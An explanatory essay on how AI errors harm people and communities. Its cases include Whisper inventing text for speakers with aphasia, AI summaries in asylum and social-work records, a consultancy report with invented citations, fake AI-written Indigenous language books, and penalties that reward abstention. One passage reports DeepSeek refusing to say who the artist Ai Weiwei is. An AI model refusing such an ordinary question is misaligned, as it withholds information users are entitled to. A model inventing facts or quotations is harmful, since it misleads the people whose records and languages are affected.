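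Writing the summary requires more judgement than transcribing. Researchers quoted by Durham University compare medical note-taking software to another clinician in the room, because it selects what matters and brings in assumptions. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that write their summaries from a temporary transcript. Errors may become harder to prove once the transcript and the recording are gone, because the summary can no longer be compared with either.

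Many errors do no harm, however. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 records contain an error and reviewers catch 60 of them. Of the other 30 errors, perhaps ten are relevant to the decision, and two change it. In this invented example, 9% of records contain an error, but only 0.2% lead to a wrong decision. If reviewers caught no errors, the same proportions would give six wrong decisions instead of two.

### Whisper and speakers with aphasia

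Speech recognisers have always misheard words, but Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, can also write whole sentences that nobody spoke. One part of Whisper turns the sound into numbers. Another part writes the text piece by piece, much as a language model does, using the probability

p(next piece | sound, text so far)

During a long pause, the sound provides little information, so the model may simply continue with text that seems likely.

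*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than a human transcript, then checked these by hand. This method misses any invention that was the same in both runs, so their count is probably too low.

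Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper had invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. When one speaker described a family waving and yelling from a truck, Whisper added, "That was pretty, extremely barbaric." The researchers classed 38% of these transcripts as harmful because they contained violence, sexual content, stereotypes, made-up facts about people, or phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" They judged only the wording. The recordings came from a research archive, and no decision about anyone depended on the transcripts.

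Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from other speakers, a statistically significant difference. The comparison depends on the unit, because people with aphasia spoke more slowly and their segments lasted about twice as long. The study's totals imply about four segments with invented text per hour of audio for speakers with aphasia and between five and six for the others, but about 1.4 and 0.8 per 1,000 words spoken. The rate per word seems more relevant to an official record, since a person with aphasia needs more time to give the same information.

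Pauses explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia had little or no detectable speech, compared with 15% for other speakers. After the researchers accounted for pauses, the number of words and the speakers' backgrounds, aphasia no longer had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level. They suggest that very old people and non-native speakers might have the same problem, but did not test this.

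Whisper has improved since then. In December 2023, after an update, it invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. Some of this drop would have happened without an update, because the inventions varied from run to run. Systems from five other companies invented nothing on the same segments, but the researchers had selected these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favours the other systems. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version, produced no harmful inventions on the recordings from this study, although it repeated text in a loop on ten of them.

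Whisper still produces text for some audio that contains no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), researchers tested it on such sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of them. On another set of sounds without speech, Aparin, Popov and colleagues cut the rate for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). These rates do not apply to ordinary interviews, which consist mostly of speech.

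### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers its tests of two tools that use language models. One summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other finds and summarises official information about applicants' home countries.

| | Interview summaries | Country information |
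|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Technical specialists checked every interview summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went through the usual process without a summary, so the 9% is not the share of applicants who were harmed.

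The Home Office found no sign that either tool made decisions better or worse. Quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar share passed. But the decision-makers had received only interview summaries that specialists had already approved, so this result doesn't show how flawed summaries would affect decisions. The pilot was also too small to compare outcomes fully across different kinds of applicants. In its evaluation, the Home Office recommends monitoring accuracy early in any wider rollout but does not require specialists to keep checking every summary.

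The 23 minutes saved was 32% of the usual time, so decision-makers apparently took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without the tool and 49 minutes with it. Since they still spent 49 minutes, they evidently did not rely on the summary alone. But the summaries gave no references to the transcript, so checking one statement could mean searching the whole interview. About six of the 26 decision-makers who answered the survey were not fully confident in the summaries.

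In *Asylum*, a ministerial written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) describes the summary tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim. The tool could still influence a decision by omitting a detail that supports the applicant's account. According to a legal opinion reported by the immigration-law website EIN, both tools create new text for decision-makers rather than just organising existing documents.

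*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, argues that summaries are riskier when an applicant's first language is not English. This is plausible, but the Home Office's evaluation gives no error rates by language that could confirm it.

### AI notes in social work

British councils have adopted note-taking software quickly. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the effects of AI on society. The institute conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used these tools.

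Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only a few minutes now and then. Many also felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway, a rural part of Scotland, reported savings of up to nine hours a week in a pilot. Before the council adopted the tool, its children's social workers worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week.

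The institute's interviews also revealed serious errors. One set of notes described signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had discussed, but the social worker removed the passage before filing the notes. Other records contained the wrong names, or irrelevant details about pets or the weather that obscured important information about a person's care. None of the social workers reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' work. The interviews don't measure how often such errors occur, and councils' own evaluations have mostly measured time savings.

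In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report on a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences, and submitted the report to the Children's Court. The state's information commissioner examined the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024). ChatGPT had described a doll used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy", according to *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025). The commissioner found that the report downplayed the risks to the child but did not change the outcome of the case (iTnews, *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*).

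### Invented references in a report on welfare penalties

A policy report can affect many people without naming any of them. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. After the report appeared in July 2025, the welfare academic Chris Rudge found that it attributed more than a dozen invented points to colleagues, according to Accounting Times.

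Letters released by DEWR include a journalist's list of the report's errors. The report cited three works that do not appear to exist, including two attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title and used it to support a principle of system design, although the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. The report's summary of Deanna Amato's court case also contained errors. The case was real, although Storyboard18 calls it fabricated.

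DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used it to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587.11. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It had already sent DEWR a corrected report, which needed further corrections in February 2026.

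No published evidence shows that the invented references changed welfare policy. Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Deloitte had an obvious interest in saying so, but the review also examined the IT system, and that work did not depend on academic references. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the web page for the report, states that the department has started to address the urgent actions the review identified.

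The report found that the system for penalising jobseekers had software defects and rules that were hard to trace back to legislation. The false references could have hurt jobseekers by discrediting these findings. DEWR warned Deloitte that the errors risked undermining the report's credibility.

### Whether human review catches mistakes

Councils and the Home Office rely on professionals to catch errors in AI-written text. But there is little evidence on how well this works, and nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how many false statements social workers or asylum decision-makers notice. Some social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute spent two minutes looking for obvious mistakes, while others checked the notes line by line and saved no time.

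*Calm-Whisper* (2025) asserts, without citing evidence, that reviewers can recognise most inventions that occur within speech. This is probably true of endless repetitions or a sentence thanking viewers, but an invented symptom is harder to recognise because it looks like something a patient might have said. Koenecke and colleagues note that a reader can easily work out that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", whereas an invented quotation can permanently change the reader's impression of the speaker.

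Parker warns that social workers may miss a slight but persistent gender bias in a summary more easily than a false fact. The bias shows only when someone compares two cases, as with Google's answers about an Algerian and an Italian.

Notes written by people also contain errors and omissions. Parker thinks that careful use of these tools may produce notes as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better. Neither the institute's interviews nor the Home Office's pilot measured errors in human notes to test this. The quality of the notes may also depend on whether social workers spend the time they save on checking. One team leader told the institute that managers might instead use that time to increase caseloads.

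People who may need care want someone to check. Meers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,102 carers in England to read one of three versions of a care assessment, then asked how fair it was. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| | Human notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
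| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Treated the applicant as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

Participants found AI notes checked by a social worker about as acceptable as human notes on some measures, but not on privacy or being treated as a person. They had read that the social worker corrected the summary where necessary, so the results show how much people value a check but not how well real checks work.

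Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that a patient who had agreed to AI transcription found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter about her. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patients' organisation Healthwatch England found such errors in Britain's public health service.

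A patient who never sees the letter, or can't read it, can't correct it. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, nobody tells asylum applicants when decision-makers use these tools in their cases, so applicants may not know there is AI-written text to check.

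## How false accounts displace a community's own knowledge

If a medical letter contains a false statement that a patient uses drugs, the patient can deny it, but the next doctor may believe the letter. The doctor then wrongs the patient a second time by dismissing the person who knows the truth first-hand. Philosophers use the term "epistemic injustice" for a wrong done to people as knowers. It can affect a whole community, for example if outsiders learn the community's language or history from a chatbot instead of its members.

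### Testimony and missing concepts

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in 2007 and distinguished two forms. One of them, testimonial injustice, occurs when people give someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates it with the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. After the city switched its supply to a polluted river, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed them, and the crisis gained national attention only after academic researchers found high levels of lead.

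Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot understand or explain their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, women struggled to say what was wrong with the way men treated them, even to people who would have believed them.

Critics object that Fricker did not fully acknowledge the Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her. Kay and colleagues accept this criticism but still build on Fricker's account. They describe four ways generative AI can contribute to epistemic injustice and give an example of each.

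| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudiced claims from its training text | GPT-3.5 repeated the claim that bereaved parents of the Parkland school shooting were paid actors |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to make falsehoods that discredit a group | Users of the forum 4chan made racist propaganda with Microsoft's image generator |
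| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents a group's experience because it lacks cultural understanding | The image generator Midjourney showed Aztec warriors smiling beside Spanish conquistadors |
| Access injustice | People get different information depending on their identity or language | GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish than in Kurdish |

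The Parkland example is weak evidence of amplification. It comes from a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked the models for false stories. GPT-3.5 produced them for 80 of 100 requests and GPT-4 for all 100. This shows that the models would write such claims on request in early 2023, but not that they would do so without being asked. The airstrike example is stronger evidence because the question was ordinary. If the reported death toll changes with the language of the question, at least one of the answers must be wrong.

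### Who commits the injustice

In Fricker's account, testimonial injustice comes from a listener's prejudice, but a language model has no prejudices in the ordinary sense. Kay and colleagues call the model an "unwitting perpetrator", but they attribute much of the wrong to the people who believe it. They argue that the injustice occurs only when people give the model too much credit and believe its false account over the testimony of the group it discredits.

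Developers can be responsible too, especially if they leave a misrepresentation in place after the people it concerns have pointed it out. Hermeneutical injustice may have no culprit, because a gap in a society's concepts can harm people even if nobody intended it. We can therefore say that a model's output contributes to an injustice without settling whether the model has beliefs.

People can trust a machine too much without being prejudiced. Someone who believes a chatbot over the residents of Flint might also believe it over a professor of chemistry. The residents would still lose credibility, but not because of who they are. Researchers could test whether prejudice plays a part by having a chatbot contradict speakers from different groups and measuring how much credibility each speaker loses. Kay and colleagues cite no experiment of this kind.

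The theory distinguishes whether an answer is false from whether it contributes to an injustice. DeepSeek-V3 gave false birthdays for Kalai, but these errors hardly damaged his standing as a source of knowledge. A response can also contribute to an injustice without being false. When reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was, it declined to answer, which removed him from the conversation.

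People who expect disbelief may stop telling others what they know, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering. Correcting a false statement may not repair this harm. If members of a community stop writing about their lives because they expect disbelief, later models will have even less of their writing to learn from.

### The loss of a community's concepts

In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) argues that models could also make communities lose concepts they already have, which the paper calls generative hermeneutical erasure. Mollema reasons that because most training text reflects Western ways of thinking, models explain things in Western terms by default and present these explanations as neutral. As people come to rely on models for searching and learning, they use their own community's concepts less, and those concepts may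 eventually disappear.

Some evidence supports the first part of the argument. When researchers asked GPT which two of "bread", "lettuce" and "oven" belong together, it tended to pair bread with lettuce because both are foods. People in rich Western countries tend to do the same, while people elsewhere more often pair bread with the oven that bakes it.

Mollema's main example concerns the Akan people of Ghana, who have concepts with no direct Western equivalent, such as *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance that a father passes on to his children. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including one about how fatherhood shapes children, and none of the answers used an Akan concept. Mollema concedes that a model can define *ntoro* when asked, but objects that it does not use the concept to explain anything unless the user brings it up.

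One objection is that marginalised and dominant groups share much of their everyday knowledge, such as what to do when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that this shared knowledge is safe from suppression because it is common in the training text. A model suppresses the knowledge that makes a culture different from others, because that knowledge is rare in the text.

This reply shows which concepts would be at risk, but not whether anyone is losing them. An English encyclopedia article on fatherhood would probably leave out *ntoro* too. Mollema also traces the problem to colonialism, which imposed foreign languages and concepts on African societies long before chatbots existed. To measure what models add, researchers would have to follow Akan speakers for years and compare how frequent and infrequent chatbot users explain such subjects. Until then, erasure is a plausible prediction of what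 would happen if chatbots became the usual teachers.

### Invented words in language books

Language learning provides more concrete evidence, because a speaker can check whether a word is right. A model has little text to learn from in a small language, so it produces faulty text. If someone publishes this text, learners could study it and developers could collect it to train later models, which may then repeat the errors.

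In 2024, Antti Arppe of the University of Alberta asked ChatGPT for the most common verbs in Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada. ChatGPT translated *mīhkwā* as "to play" in one list and "to come" in the other. It translated *nīhithaw* as "to sleep" in both lists, but as "happy" when Arppe asked for adjectives. His work-in-progress report, *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (Arppe, 2024), describes the output as largely gibberish that looks like Cree, with an occasional nugget of truth.

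Arppe was trying to work out how someone had produced a series of dubious word books sold on Amazon. The sample pages for Plains Cree contained eight verbs and seven nouns, supposedly the most frequent in the language. Five of the verbs and three of the nouns were entirely wrong. For example, the word for "beaver" was translated as "time", and the word for "and" as "thing".

The Canadian broadcaster APTN asked Kevin Lewis, who teaches Plains Cree, to look at a book of adjectives from a similar series. According to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, Lewis found that most of the words were mistranslated or made up. He also said that adjectives don't fully exist in Cree, which expresses much of its meaning through long verbs. The book therefore taught an English category as if it were part of Cree. Because the book claimed to teach the language itself, it shows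 one way of thinking replacing another more clearly than the Akan example does.

A language model probably wrote these books. APTN News ran the introduction through three AI detectors, and all three rated it entirely machine-written, though such tools make mistakes. Reporters also found no trace of the supposed author, Thomas Bear. Amazon removed the book and several others after APTN's enquiry. A similar series for Ojibwe became unavailable after complaints, then returned under new listings.

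The books can fool even people who know the field. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation, a group of First Nations in Ontario, and collects books in Anishinaabemowin. In *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, she told Anishinabek News that a book she had ordered probably looks like a great resource at first glance. She recognised the false translations when she read it, but a beginner could not have.

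Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* cites a December 2024 Montreal Gazette report that AI-generated books on Amazon for learners of Abenaki, a language of Quebec and New England, contained wrong translations and words from outside the language. Members of the Abenaki First Nation found the books demeaning to people trying to learn.

CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) reports that AI-generated history and supposed teachings of elders are circulating online, as well as vocabulary. A learner of Spanish can check a doubtful word in dozens of dictionaries, but someone who wants to check one of these teachings may need to find an elder.

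None of these reports shows how many people bought the books or learned false words from them. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist whose tribal language is Owens Valley Paiute, told Smithsonian magazine that false information about a small language spreads easily until "people start saying things wrong". His fear is reasonable, and a printed book is more likely to spread errors this way than a chat is. A chatbot may translate a word differently the second time, which gives the user a reason to doubt it, but every reader of a book sees the same mistake. If websites copy the mistake, a later model may learn it as a well-attested fact.

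### Wikipedias in small languages

Developers often train models on Wikipedia because they assume its articles are good, but in small languages this assumption can be badly wrong. In September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced that the Greenlandic edition would close. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the reasons. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translators, and more recently AI tools, had often produced nonsense, which one administrator with academic knowledge of the language had been deleting.

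Faulty machine text was only one reason for the closure. The edition also had no real community of writers, and people in Greenland seemed to view it negatively. The lack of writers made the nonsense so hard to control, because almost nobody was there to notice it or write something better.

Other Wikipedia editions contain a lot of automated text but are not nonsense. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026), which compares language editions, checked 106 Swahili articles and flagged 44 (41.5%) as the work of bots or a translation tool. The share was 15% in Hindi and at most 7% in most European editions. The flags were based on user names and records of translation-tool use, so they don't show whether an article was wrong or whether a Swahili speaker had corrected it.

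The study also provides some evidence against the fear that automated articles make every edition describe the world the same way. Its measure of how differently editions treat religion barely changed when the researchers left out the flagged articles (0.032 instead of 0.034). But this average across many languages could hide a larger change in Swahili.

The same amount of faulty text does much more damage in a small language than in a large one. In the following invented example, someone adds 10,000 machine-written articles to each of two Wikipedias. Serious errors occur in 2% of human-written articles and 30% of machine-written ones.

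| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Articles written by people | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Machine-written articles added | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine-written share afterwards | 1% | 67% |
| Articles with serious errors before | 2% | 2% |
| Articles with serious errors afterwards | 2.3% | 20.7% |

In reality the gap would probably be wider, because the machine would also make more errors in the small language.

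Wikipedia is only part of the training text, and the wider web has a similar problem. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that machine translations dominate the translated text on the web in lower-resource languages for which machine translation is available. Much of it seems to come from low-quality articles in English, translated into many languages at once, probably for advertising revenue. A model that learns Swahili from such pages learns translation errors and subject matter that Swahili speakers did not choose.

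Two kinds of experiment suggest that low-quality text makes later models worse. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) describes earlier research in which models trained on Arabic Wikipedia articles produced by bots or automatic translation did worse than models trained on articles written by people. For *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), researchers filtered every non-English edition and removed a large share of the text, including placeholder articles and passages in the wrong language. Models trained on the remaining text mostly did as well as models trained on the unfiltered text, or better, and the gains were largest for the lowest-quality editions.

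These experiments also show that developers can interrupt the loop by leaving bad text out of the training data. This is harder when the bad text is fluent, because a filter that catches repeated templates may miss a well-formed article full of invented words. Most of the faulty text in these experiments was of an older kind, written by simple bots or from templates, so estimates of how much text from current language models damages later models in the same language still rest mostly on inference.

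The most pessimistic forecast involves model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models can gradually lose whatever was rare in the original text. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, a 2026 position paper, argues that collapse would affect low-resource and marginalised communities first and most severely. This is plausible, since these communities have the least human text to dilute machine output. But it is a forecast, and the paper leaves important questions open, such as whether collapse would look different in languages like Swahili that build long words from many parts.

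Researchers have found evidence for separate steps of the loop, but nobody appears to have traced a false word from a model, through a book or website, into a later model or a learner's speech.

### Models that stand in for people

Researchers and companies sometimes replace a community more directly, by asking a model to answer as a member of the group instead of interviewing people from it. Kay and colleagues think simulating other people's experiences could build empathy, but they warn against appropriation.

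There is good reason to doubt that such simulations are accurate. Jacqueline Brixey, a computer scientist who built a chatbot that speaks Choctaw, told Smithsonian magazine that ChatGPT makes up stories and presents them as tribal stories. When o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 invented patients for medical cases, they greatly exaggerated how many people with various diseases were Black. A simulated interview could exaggerate a group's opinions in the same way.

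Even an accurate imitation of an interviewee would leave out some of what a person can do, such as reject the question, explain a concept the interviewer has never heard of, or withdraw from the study. A model can only draw on text that people have already written, so it is least useful for learning about groups that have written little. If its answers replace the interviews, the group also loses its part in research about itself. This fits what Mollema calls participatory injustice, the exclusion of people from a practice of gaining knowledge. A researcher who uses simulated answers only to test the wording of a questionnaire, and then interviews people, does not exclude anyone in this way.

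### Tools that speakers control

Many Indigenous researchers use AI to teach and document their languages, and some tools can't make certain errors. Danielle Boyer, an Anishinaabe roboticist from Michigan, designed the Skobot, a small robot that sits on a child's shoulder and speaks Anishinaabemowin. According to Smithsonian magazine, when a child asks how to say a word, an AI model interprets the question and picks a recording of a real child's voice. The model may pick the wrong recording, but it can't invent a word. Boyer's team uses the robots alongside language classes and turns down individuals who ask to buy one.

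Coleman's translator for Owens Valley Paiute has a different safeguard. No public collection of Paiute text is large enough to train an ordinary translator, so Coleman gives a language model the vocabulary and grammar rules. Coleman says this guarantees grammatical sentences, though the model sometimes has to express the meaning in a roundabout way. A learner could still get a grammatical sentence that doesn't quite mean what they wanted.

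A language with a nearly empty Wikipedia can still support a good AI translator, as Greenlandic does. The newspaper Sermitsiaq has published all its articles in both Danish and Greenlandic since 1958, so it has a large archive of human translations. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) reports that the newspaper and the company Media Catch developed an AI translator that worked well, and that all the newspaper's human translators kept their jobs. The praise for the translator comes from Masaana Egede of Sermitsiaq, not from an independent test.

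General chatbots can also help, but more with translating out of a minority language than into it. When the Greenlandic broadcaster KNR tried ChatGPT, its editor-in-chief was impressed by the translations into Danish, according to Polar Journal. Most of the faults occurred in translations into Greenlandic. Publishing ChatGPT's Greenlandic adds any errors to the language's written record, unlike using ChatGPT to read a Greenlandic text.

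Languages are not necessarily safe without these tools either. Sara Child, a Kwakiutl educator on Vancouver Island, told The Logic (2026) that her people's language, Kwak'wala, is "trapped" in an education system that still follows colonial ideas. Decades of work in schools have had mixed results across Canada's Indigenous languages. But the reports on the new tools describe how the tools work and who made them, and do not measure whether they produce more speakers.

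Control over their stories and recordings matters to these communities as much as accuracy. In 1890, an anthropologist recorded Passamaquoddy stories and songs, some of them sacred, and the local tribes had no access to the recordings for nearly a century. Brixey and Boyer let people withdraw their recordings at any time. Coleman's tribe tells certain stories only in winter, so a chatbot that recited one in July would break that rule even if it got every word right.

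## What reduces the harm, and who must put errors right

Most people use general chatbots, which can invent words, unlike a robot that only plays recordings. Developers can reduce false answers by making these chatbots abstain when they are unsure, look facts up, check their answers for likely errors or express doubt. Several of these remedies work less well in languages and on subjects with little text, where errors are most common. When a chatbot still gives a false answer, the law mostly helps people who can show that the answer concerned or harmed them personally.

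### Penalties for wrong answers

Most tests of language models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that mistakes should lose points. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

t / (1 − t)

points. A mistake therefore costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

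p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, if a model is 80% confident, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence the expected score falls to −0.2 points, and the model should abstain.

Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a mistake does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A wrong eviction deadline harms a tenant without savings more than one with savings, so any single threshold will suit some people better than others.

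In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues tested how penalties change the apparent value of a safeguard. They gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the average score per question, first with no penalty and then with a stated penalty of 1 point.

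| | No penalty, no safeguard | No penalty, safeguard | Penalty, no safeguard | Penalty, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When wrong answers carried no penalty, the safeguard lowered every model's score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Yet it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. When wrong answers were penalised, the safeguard raised every score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

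Some tests already penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. On average, this still rewards a guess that is 51% likely to be right, which is a low standard for a question about a drug dose.

It is less clear that models respond sensibly to a stated penalty. The four models in the later paper abstained more as the threshold rose. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points for ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and found almost no change in how often they abstained. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Many of these models were smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Scores improved considerably when Wang and colleagues used each model's stated confidence to decide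 for it when to abstain.

Models may also abstain because of a prompt's wording rather than the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a prompt line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. These experiments mostly changed the prompt, and penalties in the tests developers try to do well on could have a stronger effect. However, when Moon trained one small model to follow stated thresholds, it did not follow new ones consistently.

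### Fewer falsehoods and less service

Even a model that follows the threshold perfectly will abstain more often on poorly documented subjects. Suppose it clears the threshold on 90% of questions about group A and 40% about group B. Suppose also that its answers above the threshold are right 95% of the time, and its guesses below it would be right 40% of the time. These invented numbers give the following results for 1,000 questions about each group.

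| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers if the model always answers | 105 | 380 |
| False answers if it abstains below the threshold | 45 | 20 |
| Right answers if it always answers | 895 | 620 |
| Right answers if it abstains below the threshold | 855 | 380 |
| Questions without an answer | 100 | 600 |

Abstention prevents 360 false answers about group B and only 60 about group A. It also removes 240 right answers about group B and leaves most questions about that group unanswered. With a penalty of 3 points, abstaining is clearly worthwhile for both groups. But the score counts a non-answer as harmless, which is true only if people can easily find the answer elsewhere.

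*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a system decline to answer when it is unsure usually improves its average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. This worked better in systems that were already equally accurate for every group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that systems tend to be least certain about under-represented groups. Developers can set a separate confidence threshold for each group to keep every group's error rate below the same limit, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), but the groups with the most errors still get the fewest answers.

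The real gap can be much wider than in the invented example. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven open models the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. On average, a model could answer 7.6% of the questions in an African language, starting with those it was most confident about, before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English.

Only part of this shortfall came from missing knowledge. If the models' confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, they could have answered 50.8% of the questions at the same error rate. But when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, confidence was higher for the right answer in only 60% of pairs in the African languages, compared with 82% in English. After adjusting for question difficulty, translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap.

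Grimbly cannot tell whether the models are worse at judging their own answers in African languages or whether the questions are harder for them in those languages. When he compared the African languages with only the hardest English questions, the difference in confidence almost disappeared. The cause does not matter to a person who needs an answer in Wolof. But the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better.

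When developers set a threshold for accepting a model's answers in English, speakers of other languages can get fewer answers or more false ones. In *XDecideBench* (2026), researchers chose thresholds to keep errors near 5% in English. On one task, the error rate stayed close to that target in other languages, but one model accepted only 10.8% of Swahili decisions, compared with 46.8% of English ones. On another task, the thresholds let through more errors, and one model's average error rate reached 22.4% in languages with little web text.

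The gap between English and other languages also depends on the task. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared error rates when a system answered only the half of requests it was most confident about. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the error rate was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu, the worst language. On an easier test, the average language was only 2 percentage points worse than English.

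A chatbot that declines to answer can do less harm by directing the user to a good source. *KGHaluBench* (2026) calls this "constructive abstention". In its test, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, so how a chatbot declines can matter a great deal. A tenant who gets the number of a free legal advice line is better off than one who gets only "I don't know". But the number helps only if the service exists, has staff who speak the tenant's language and answers before the deadline.

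### Retrieval needs good documents

Retrieval can fill most of a gap in a model's knowledge if the right document exists. When Coelho and colleagues supplied the relevant articles, models judged African news almost as well as North American news. But a chatbot has to find the article itself, and there may be nothing to find about a village whose history nobody wrote down. A search may also return a bad document, such as a dictionary full of invented Cree or an old medical page with the race-adjusted formula for kidney function.

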